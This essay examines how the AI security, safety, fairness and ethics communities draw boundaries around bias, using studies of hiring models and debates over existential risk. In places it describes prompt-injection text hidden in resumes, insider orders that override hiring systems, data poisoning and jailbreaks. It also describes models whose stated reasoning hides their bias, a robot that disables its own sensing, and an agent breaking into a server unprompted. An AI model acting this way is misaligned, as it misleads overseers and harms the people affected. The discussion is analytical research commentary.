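# Whether bias and ethics belong in AI security: how the boundary is drawn and what it changes

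## The four research communities and the failures they share

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from deliberate attacks. It grew out of computer security and overlaps with AI safety, fairness and ethics, whose researchers often study the same systems and sometimes the same failures. The boundaries between these fields are not settled. For example, when a model treats one group of people worse than another, different people may call that bias a security problem, a safety problem, both or neither.

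A hiring model, meaning a language model that an employer uses to sort job applications, might reject qualified applicants from one group more often than equally qualified applicants from another. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts the journalist Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down resumes containing the word "women's". In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies, must face discrimination claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false.

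### One failure, four descriptions

The fairness community measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment or error rates between groups of people. Its researchers already have a good description of the hiring failure, and their next step is to measure it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a method from labour economics. The study created pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education and job history, gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and prompted fourteen models for a yes or no on each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black names, so correcting them for the old bias would presumably have made things worse. The community's usual remedies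 are better training data, adjusted decision thresholds and regular audits.

The safety community studies accidents, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control in advanced AI. A safety researcher would see a model that does not follow its instructions, and would want to know what inside the model is responsible. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told several models not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. (Gao and colleagues' prompts named the firm but had no such details, which may be why their gaps are so much smaller.) The bias was not visible in the models'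 written reasoning, which offered neutral-sounding justifications. Karvonen and Marks then located the patterns in each model's internal activity that track race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This brought the gap below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%.

Security researchers protect systems against deliberate attack, so they would first ask whether somebody deliberately caused the rejections. An insider who wanted to keep out one group could do so with little more than unauthorised orders to the hiring system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested a hiring system against staff who issued orders beyond their authority, including orders to reject a candidate who met every requirement. These orders succeeded about 65% of the time without proper controls, but only 1% of the time once the system had explicit rules about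 who may order what and kept those rules separate from the text it was judging. Applicants attack these systems too. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 200,000 real resumes and found hidden text meant to sway the software in about 1% of them. If nobody deliberately caused the rejections, many security researchers would say that the case is not theirs. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the same line between unintentional failures and intentional attacks.

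The ethics community studies the rights, power and social effects involved in AI, often with methods from law and social science. Its members would ask what the employer owes the applicant, and perhaps whether a model should be turning people away at all. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers describe instant rejections as "dystopian", and one doubts that many blind applicants ever reach a human being. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Putting a human in the decision made people about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% had a statistically indistinguishable effect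 of 28.5 points. A right to human review after a rejection added about 16 points, whether errors were rare or common. People might choose differently with a job at stake, but these survey results suggest that applicants would want human involvement even if the model were perfectly even-handed. The remedies this community proposes are appeal rights, legal duties and sometimes a decision not to use the model.

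### Where the communities publish and overlap

Security researchers have their own long-standing conferences, such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and a newer one for machine learning, SaTML. Fairness and ethics researchers share the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). However, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 65.8% of ethics papers at the mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, compared with 97.1% of safety papers.

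Many people belong to more than one community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers by whether they used the vocabulary of safety, of ethics (in which they include fairness) or of both. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were. The 51% probably overstates the overlap, since a single ethics keyword in a career of safety papers is enough to make an author "mixed". The Karvonen and Marks paper is an example of this overlap. Its subject is discrimination, its method comes from safety research, and Marks works at Anthropic, a company that builds frontier models. Relations between safety and ethics researchers are not always friendly. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a classification of these relations that runs from "radical confrontation" through mutual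 disengagement to deliberate attempts to bridge the two fields.

### Terms that cross the boundary

"Bias" can mean group bias or ideological bias. Group bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or serves groups of people, as in the hiring case. Ideological bias is a systematic slant towards a political position or a state's account of events. A model that repeats one government's version of a war is ideologically biased even if it treats all its users alike, and comparing callback rates would not detect this.

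The security vocabulary starts from the threat model, which describes what the defender protects, from whom, and what the attacker wants and can do. In the resume study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker is an applicant who wants a favourable screening result. The applicant has full control over the resume file and knows that employers use automated screening, but cannot see how the particular system works. A vulnerability is a weakness that such an attacker can exploit, while a flaw is any reportable defect in an AI system, whether or not an attacker is involved. The hiring gap is therefore a flaw, but it is a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it.

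Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Alignment means making a model's goals and conduct match what its developers, its users or society intend. These intentions can conflict. A model that follows an instruction to favour applicants who "fit the culture" may match the employer's intentions but violate society's. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

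### Two measures

Fairness researchers often report the difference in positive-decision rates between groups:

gap = P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)

The gap is the share of group A who get a yes minus the share of group B who do. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues' paired-resume audit had 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them only the White-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. In all the other pairs both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs cancel out. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. Among real applicants a gap might come partly from differences in qualifications, but the two candidates in each pair have the same qualifications.

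An average gap near zero can hide large individual differences, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect when they varied Indian surnames by caste category. Yet one model scored the same resume at 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and at 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", and in another case the difference ran the other way. The researchers chose these examples afterwards, so the examples show that large individual differences occur, but not how often they occur.

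Security researchers and red teams usually report the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks judged successful / attacks attempted

Attack success rates are harder to interpret than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Another model often judges whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes. The rate also depends on which attacks are tried and how many times. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing under comparable threat models.

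A 2-point gap and a 2% attack success rate measure different things. The gap describes how a system treats two groups in ordinary use. It does not grow with repetition, but the number of people harmed does. Across a million applications from the disfavoured group, even a 1-point gap means 10,000 people lose a callback. The attack success rate describes how often deliberate attempts to break the system work, and a persistent attacker can make eventual success nearly certain even when the rate is small.

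### Boundary-work, and why the label matters

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) coined the term boundary-work for the arguments scientists use to distinguish their own activity from other people's. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as a matter of useful, observable facts when he was competing with the Church for authority. When his rivals were engineers, whose steam engines were clearly useful, he presented science as pure theory. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical. He argues that people choose which true description to stress, and that the choice tends to serve their interests.

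Gieryn lists three such interests: expanding into a rival's territory, keeping rivals out of one's own, and avoiding blame for what others do with one's work. A research community might similarly claim bias to gain influence, exclude it to protect a specialism, or disown it to avoid blame for it. This extrapolates from Gieryn's three cases, which all concern the boundary between science and non-science, though he suggested that disciplines and specialties within science use the same style of argument.

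Where the boundary is drawn has practical effects. Gieryn's examples are that universities teach chemistry and not alchemy, and that the US National Science Foundation pays for physicists and not psychics. In AI, whether a problem is labelled security or fairness can determine what gets tested. A security team would have attacked the system that Roy and colleagues built and correctly reported an alarming success rate, while a fairness team would have varied the surnames and correctly reported no significant effect. The label can also determine who is responsible. Workday's defence is partly that its tools do not make hiring decisions. If a court agreed, the employers would have to answer for those decisions.

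Definitions of "safety" differ on whether bias counts. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-standing engineering standard that defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. An unfair rejection is hardly a safety problem by that definition. But *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, includes biased outputs among the risks, and the British government has interpreted AI safety as covering both accidental and deliberate harms. The government's testing institute has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

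Safety and security failures can overlap, although there is a good case for keeping the fields apart. The two often need different expertise and techniques, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) observes, and someone who is excellent at finding hidden text in a resume may know nothing about employment law. But Zhang and colleagues found that the use of hidden text varies with applicants' demographics, so an employer who automatically rejected every flagged resume would turn away some groups more often than others. That security fix would change the fairness measure, quite possibly with nobody checking. Simple fairness tests also failed to detect the bias that Karvonen and Marks uncovered, which needed no attacker and left no trace in the model's stated reasoning.

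The boundary could be a useful division of labour, or it could leave some harms that no community is responsible for. Much depends on whether, when one community decides that a failure is not its business, another has both the mandate and the means to take it on.

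## How each community has claimed or disowned bias

### Security: from a bug to a neighbouring discipline

Some security researchers treated bias as part of their field early on. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) called unfair treatment by software a new kind of bug, and wanted programmers to check for it as rigorously as they check for security and privacy bugs. One example was Staples, an office retailer that often gave online discounts to customers who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Poorer customers generally lived farther from such stores, so they tended to pay more, even though the pricing software had no data on income.

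FairTest is a tool for finding such cases. It defines the bug as a strong association between a program's outputs and a protected characteristic, such as race or age, that appears in a meaningful group of users and has no acceptable explanation. The tool repeatedly splits users into smaller groups, choosing the split that makes the association strongest, and then checks the result on fresh data. One test used a model that predicts how often a patient will visit hospital in the next year. The model's average error was low, at 0.42 on a logarithmic scale. But among patients with a history of urgent care, it was 1.07 for those aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger ones. For high-confidence predictions, age made almost no difference to the error. An insurer could therefore limit premium adjustments to patients with such predictions, who made up about half of the total.

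The words "acceptable explanation" make bias harder to compare with other bugs. The team also tested a film recommender, which suggested slightly lower-rated films to women than to men. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for what each person had watched before, and they concluded that nothing needed fixing. That is probably right, but it is a judgement about what people are owed, and a leaked password requires no such judgement.

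FairTest also assumes honest developers who want to find their own mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues left deliberately planted biases to future work, so their version of the problem has no attacker. When they presented the tool at a European security conference in April 2017, a slide compared the biases FairTest looks for with functionality, performance and reliability bugs, and did not mention security.

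*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks and defences from the same period, lists fairness and accountability among the goals of defence. Fairness means preventing biased outputs, and accountability means explaining why the model produced them. Here the survey does consider an attacker, a dishonest data collector who manipulates the training data so that the model discriminates against certain groups. It adds that historical data carries social biases even without such manipulation. One remedy it cites trains the model against an adversary, a second model that predicts a person's sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions. Once the adversary does no better than chance, the predictions no longer reveal the attribute.

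The long 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues gives fairness only a paragraph, but it gives AI safety less. It puts safety outside its scope and refers the reader to a paper by Dario Amodei and others. So at least one prominent group of security researchers seems to have seen bias as closer to their work than AI safety was.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) aims to unite those two fields and places fairness among the "other disciplines" that matter to AI risk, alongside privacy and copyright. It calls the overlaps "noteworthy". This is much milder than insisting that bias belongs to another field, but it may have much the same effect on a reader who wants to know what a security team should test.

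### Fairness and ethics: the operator as the adversary

Fairness researchers have moved towards security from their own field. Many of their audits already resemble attacks on a system whose workings are secret, because the auditor invents users and infers from the system's answers how it treats people. Gao and colleagues' hiring study used paired resumes in this way. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, held a workshop for software security practitioners, AI developers, and researchers on bias and fairness. The workshop's description lists adversarial attacks, bugs and "simple misapplication" together as things that can make an AI system fail, and the differences between them may not matter much to the people harmed.

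In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) consider cases where the company that runs the system is itself the problem. They argue that most fairness research produces fixes that only the company can apply, and so assumes that the company wants to apply them. They propose "protective optimization technologies", tools that affected people can use from outside the company without anyone's permission.

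They make part of the case mathematically. Suppose a company can adjust its system's settings, θ. Let B(θ) be the real benefit of those settings to everybody they affect, including people who never use the system. The company does not know B. It works with its own estimate, which may include a fairness measure. Even a well-meaning company will then choose settings θ\* that look best by its estimate, when it would have chosen θ° had it known the truth. The harm is the difference:

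ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB means that people are worse off than they could have been. For one class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that when the error in the estimate of B is small, the loss grows roughly with the square of that error. A home-rental platform might accept guests of every race equally and still disrupt the neighbourhood, because its estimate left out the neighbours. Even knowing B exactly would not always help. A face recognition system that works equally well on every skin colour can still violate everyone's privacy if its purpose is surveillance.

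Kulynych and colleagues' worked example is about traffic, not discrimination. Waze, a navigation app, sends drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, when the nearby highway is slow. The researchers modelled the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, and computed the cheapest set of streets to slow down so that no route through town would be faster than the highway. With no changes, through traffic starts when highway speed falls to about 31 miles per hour. If the town can make its streets take up to 75% longer to drive, through traffic doesn't start until highway speed falls to 19 miles per hour. These results are calculated from map data, and nobody tried the changes on real streets. The calculation also counts only the town's interests, not those of the drivers who stay in the traffic jam. Kulynych and colleagues accept that some of these tools will move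 a harm elsewhere instead of removing it.

*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) describes how people near busy routes reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets to make Waze send drivers elsewhere. Waze's security team would presumably see this as an attack with false data.

The same reversal applies to hiring. Kulynych and colleagues list Jobscan, which helps applicants edit their resumes to get past automated screening, as a tool applicants could use against racial or gender bias. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues' resume study, the attacker is an applicant who plants hidden text to sway the software. Honest editing differs from planting hidden text, but a biased screening system would give applicants a reason to try both. In a more recent proposal, *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), users pool their queries to build a working copy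 of a system that harms them, then use the copy to design inputs that change the original's decisions. Papernot and colleagues had listed this kind of model extraction as an attack.

### Safety: which accidents count

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), to which Papernot and colleagues referred their readers, did a great deal to define AI safety as a technical field. It describes five problems, using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Amodei and colleagues say that they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, but that their own subject is accidents. Near the end, the paper lists related topics that have "both urgency and great promise", including fairness, which gets a one-line question about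 how to stop systems from discriminating.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident broadly enough to include bias. In their definition, an accident happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Amazon's recruiting tool fits that description well. One of their suggested experiments concerns speech recognition, which they say performs poorly on accented speech and is usually overconfident about its wrong transcriptions. They treat this as distributional shift, meaning that the data in use differs from the training data, and do not ask who has the accents or how the errors affect those speakers. A fairness researcher would call the same problem a difference in error rates between groups of people.

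*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) distanced itself from talk of superintelligent machines as well as from bias. It said such talk could become "unnecessarily speculative", and it listed the "futurist community" as another neighbouring group with different methods. Like the earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) put fairness and ethics under related agendas and strongly supported them.

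Other safety researchers treated bias as part of their field. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), whose writers included people from OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists fairness and safety together among its principles. It proposes checking both with the same methods, drawn largely from computer security, including red teams, outside audits, and rewards for people who report biases or safety faults.

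Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, replied to Amodei and colleagues by comparing three of the five problems with real failures. (The reply appears to date from about 2020, when both worked at the AI Now Institute.) In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. US crash investigators found that Uber's managers could already review what operators did but rarely did so, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Better engineering alone might therefore not have solved the lack of supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car but had come to rely on it too much to do so in time.

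In a third case, Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without a law to force it. The "side effect" was a harm to other people that the company had a reason to accept, so a definition of accidents based on what the designer wanted won't cover it.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate three problems with a handful of cases chosen to fit them, so their evidence cannot show how common such failures are. They also say very little about group bias. They argue more broadly that safety depends on companies, users and the people affected, and that developers should not decide alone what counts as a failure. This is close to Kulynych and colleagues' complaint about fairness research. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends that complaint to both bias measures and alignment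 training, criticising them as technical fixes to parts of a system whose safety depends on the whole. These critics want to claim the word "safety" and give it a different meaning.

### The quarrel of 2023

Until 2023 the two sides had mostly been polite about each other's work or ignored it. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the costs and biases of large language models. Gebru's job at Google had ended in a dispute over that paper.

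The four Stochastic Parrots researchers replied to the pause letter before the end of the month. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but objected to what they saw as hype about imaginary powerful minds. The harms they cared about were already happening because of companies' decisions, and included exploited workers, data taken without consent, and power concentrated in very few hands. They wanted regulation to force companies to be open and accountable. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for a pause as evidence that safety and ethics researchers share a basic critique of unchecked AI development, but these four seem to have felt they shared little with the letter.

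In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced he was leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks Gebru had raised. *Whose Safety?* quotes his answer that the possibility of machines becoming much smarter than people and taking our place was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, similarly said that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

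Hinton's ranking is easy to defend if it concerns only how bad the worst outcome would be. But what people should work on also depends on how likely each harm is, how much they could do about it and how many others are already trying. Tegmark's argument that extinction would end every other problem leaves out the same factors. An asteroid impact could also cause extinction, but few people think work on employment law should wait because of that risk.

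In 2024, according to *Whose Safety?*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced much of the safety movement to a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that we should give great moral weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle inherits its ideas about IQ and intelligence from early eugenics, and that it drives people to build the technology they fear by pairing a promised utopia with a threatened apocalypse.

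An idea's ancestry does not determine whether it is true, so even a complete proof of descent from eugenics would not settle whether people can control a very capable AI system. The ancestry is also mixed. Amodei and colleagues drew mostly on ordinary machine learning and control engineering, although one of them was supported by a Future of Life Institute grant, according to their acknowledgements.

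History might still explain which harms a field overlooks, and *Whose Safety?* uses it that way. Of the 2,182 safety papers in its sample, only 8 mention race. But the study put each paper into a single category and included discrimination in its definition of ethics research, so a paper on racial bias would usually have been classed as ethics rather than safety. The low number may therefore reflect how the study divided the papers as well as what safety researchers neglect.

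### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harm?

The worry about distraction predates the pause letter. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), one expert said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. In June 2023, Gebru called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. The same month, an editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

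In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalised the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today, so that they could test its steps. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) The premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

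They find the causes unproven. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics and civil society groups. These are fair points against stating the causal story as fact, but they do not show that it is false. The formal version also omits the plainest form of the worry, which Roytburg and Miller do give: talent, money and attention are limited, so what goes to one problem cannot go to another. They call the result "deferred justice" because fairness has to wait until the speculative risks are under control.

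Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

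The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Only one result suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. In every condition, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

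This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias. But the test is fairly weak, because headlines that shift concern about extinction by only a quarter of a point are unlikely to displace much else. Participants can also rate every problem highly, whereas a funder who spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

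Two other studies suggest that catastrophe has not taken over the wider discussion. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage in 27 countries and found that existential risk was a small part of it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Discrimination was not in the top five, but ethics researchers have worried about the second and third choices for years, and no concern was chosen by as many as a third of the experts. Neither study examined funding, where distraction would do the most damage.

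### What each community gained or avoided

The scientists Gieryn studied redrew boundaries to expand, keep rivals out or avoid blame. Nothing in these texts proves that their writers had such motives, but most of their moves to claim or disown bias brought some advantage.

Security researchers who called bias a bug could apply their testing methods to a new class of failures. Those who later treated fairness as a neighbouring field avoided having to decide when a difference between groups is acceptable, a problem that arose with FairTest. Security teams have no special training for that decision, and a company's lawyers might prefer that they not put it in writing.

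Amodei and colleagues left out superintelligence, which kept them from sounding like futurists, and fairness, which kept them out of arguments about who bears the harm and who should pay. This narrower scope gave them a list of problems that machine learning engineers could start on immediately. It also let critics describe their field as indifferent to discrimination, a charge that later remarks by Hinton and Tegmark made easier to believe.

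Fairness and ethics researchers gained methods that do not depend on a company's goodwill, and the words "adversary" and "safety" gave their work some urgency. They also took on a problem that security researchers know well, which is that adversaries respond. *Test-Time Collective Action* notes that a company can train its next model to resist a public tool, and a company that expects its users to manipulate the system has a reason to treat all of them as attackers.

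Each side in the dispute avoided the other's evidence. People can call existential risk a distraction without saying whether it is real, and those who rank it above discrimination can agree that discrimination is serious without doing anything about it.

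## Defining security by the presence of an attacker

Researchers who distinguish AI security from AI safety usually say that security deals with deliberate attacks and safety deals with failures nobody intended. Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff, computer scientists at Ohio State University, explain this distinction in detail in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. They define AI security as the ability to withstand intentional attacks while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means keeping secrets secret, preventing tampering and keeping the system running.

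### Noise and forgery

They explain the difference with an analogy from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a line where random noise may change some characters. She adds a checksum, a short code that anyone can compute from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives and checks that he gets the same code. Real checksums are more elaborate, but a simple one adds up the digits of the message and keeps the last digit of the total. If Alice sends 250, the checksum is 7. If noise turns the message into 290, Bob gets 1, because 2 + 9 + 0 = 11. He received a 7, so he knows something went wrong.

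Now suppose Eve intercepts the message and wants Bob to read 950. She knows the formula too, so she changes the 7 to a 4 and Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message:

against noise: S = CRC(m)

against a forger: S = MAC(m, k)

Here m is the message, k is a key that only Alice and Bob know, and S is the code sent with the message. CRC is a widely used checksum. Eve can see m and S, but without k she cannot work out the right code for a different message.

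Lin, Sun and Shroff conclude that accidents and attacks need different "toolboxes". If anything, their case is stronger than the analogy suggests, because an authentication code also catches noise, so Alice could protect herself against both problems with one tool. An employer has no such tool for its hiring model, since it could guard its training data perfectly and still train the model on twenty years of its own prejudiced decisions.

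Under their rule, that kind of bias belongs to safety. Lin's slides for a talk in October 2025 list "Bias in hiring algorithms" under the heading "The AI didn't mean to fail". The opposite heading, "Someone made the AI fail", includes a jailbreak of ChatGPT, a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions. On this account, security requires an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Amazon's recruiting tool was an asset with an obvious weakness, but it had no adversary. Lin and colleagues do accept that a bias can later become a security risk, since someone who can predict a model's biases might use them to spread targeted disinformation.

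Other recent work draws a similar line. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which draws on taxonomies from the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts bias and hallucination under safety and adversarial threats under security. The network equipment maker Cisco (2025) says in its own framework that the two terms are still "inconsistently defined", and it includes human values and ethics in safety.

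### Which side needs protection

A rival rule separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, which often include an adversary, from harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, draws a similar distinction, taken from Bloomfield and Rushby's work on AI safety frameworks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Zhao would like Chinese engineers to keep it for safety and use *anbao*, which suggests guarding, for security.

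Hiring bias also counts as a safety problem under this rule. Khlaaf's examples of hazards include a language model whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. To show how to fill in a risk table, she rates this hazard's severity as critical and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten, though neither rating comes from measurements. She considers threat modelling a poor way to measure such harms because security engineers designed it to protect a system from the outside world.

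The two rules differ on intended harm. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety covers only unintended harm, while Khlaaf insists that safety must also cover the harm a system does while working exactly as its builders intended. Her example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane for a turn. It could do so by cutting someone off, so it also needs a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

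If an employer deliberately sets its model to reject older applicants, the harm is intended, so it falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety. It also falls outside their definition of security, because the employer controls the system and nobody has attacked it. Read literally, the two definitions exclude some of the clearest cases of discrimination. Khlaaf's rule clearly covers this one. Kulynych and colleagues were worried about the same situation, in which the company running the system causes the harm.

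Xiangyu Qi and colleagues use both rules in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They treat the direction of protection and the presence of an attacker as separate questions, and add a difference in how researchers calculate risk. Let θ stand for the model's settings and L(θ, x) for how badly the model does on input x. In simplified form:

for accidents: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over ordinary inputs

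for attacks: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over inputs an attacker could choose

A failure that ordinary users trigger once in a million attempts barely changes the average, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time. If safety concerns average behavior and security concerns the worst case, most fairness measures belong with safety, because a gap in callback rates is a difference between two averages. FairTest is harder to place because it searches for the groups of users for whom bias is strongest, which is closer to looking for the worst case.

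The rules also help explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research point out that the bomb-making instructions people extract from models are often naive and impractical, so little harm follows. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is part of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure whatever the model writes. A system can therefore fail at security without hurting anyone outside it. Harm can also occur without a security breach, since a biased hiring model can hurt thousands of people.

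Qi and colleagues are flexible about definitions, as long as risk management explicitly includes both sets of goals. Their best evidence comes from medical devices. US rules already required manufacturers to manage risks, but regulators still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that this included cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. Bias could easily be overlooked in the same way under a mandate that mentions only security.

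### Six cases

Suppose a hiring model gives callbacks to 30% of qualified applicants from group A and 20% of equally qualified applicants from group B. The employer trained it on past decisions by managers who favoured group A. Under the attacker test, this gap is a safety failure because nobody tampered with the system. The protection test depends on who or what is harmed, and it gives the same result because the applicants are outside the system.

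Suppose instead that the managers were fair, but a contractor with a grudge slipped doctored records into the training data, and the model ended up with the same 10-point gap. Under the attacker test, this is now a security failure. The protection test gives two answers, because the contractor harmed the system and the system harmed the applicants. Qi and colleagues describe this kind of chain, in which a security failure leads to a safety harm.

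The applicants in group B lose the same number of callbacks either way. The two models could even have identical parameters, and then no test of the models alone could show which field each belonged to.

| Case | Attacker test | Protection test |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring model learns bias from old data | Safety | Safety: it harms applicants |
| Someone plants the same bias with poisoned data | Security | Both: the attacker harms the system, which harms applicants |
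| Applicants exploit the bias | Security, if what they do counts as an attack; the bias itself remains a safety flaw | Both: they manipulate the system, and other applicants may lose out |
| A chatbot serves dialect speakers worse | Safety | Safety, if worse service counts as harm |
| A model repeats a state's narratives | Depends on how the narratives got there | Safety, and also security if someone tampered with the data |
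| An agent breaks into a server unprompted | Safety for the agent's developer; security for the server's owner | Safety for the agent's developer; security for the server's owner |

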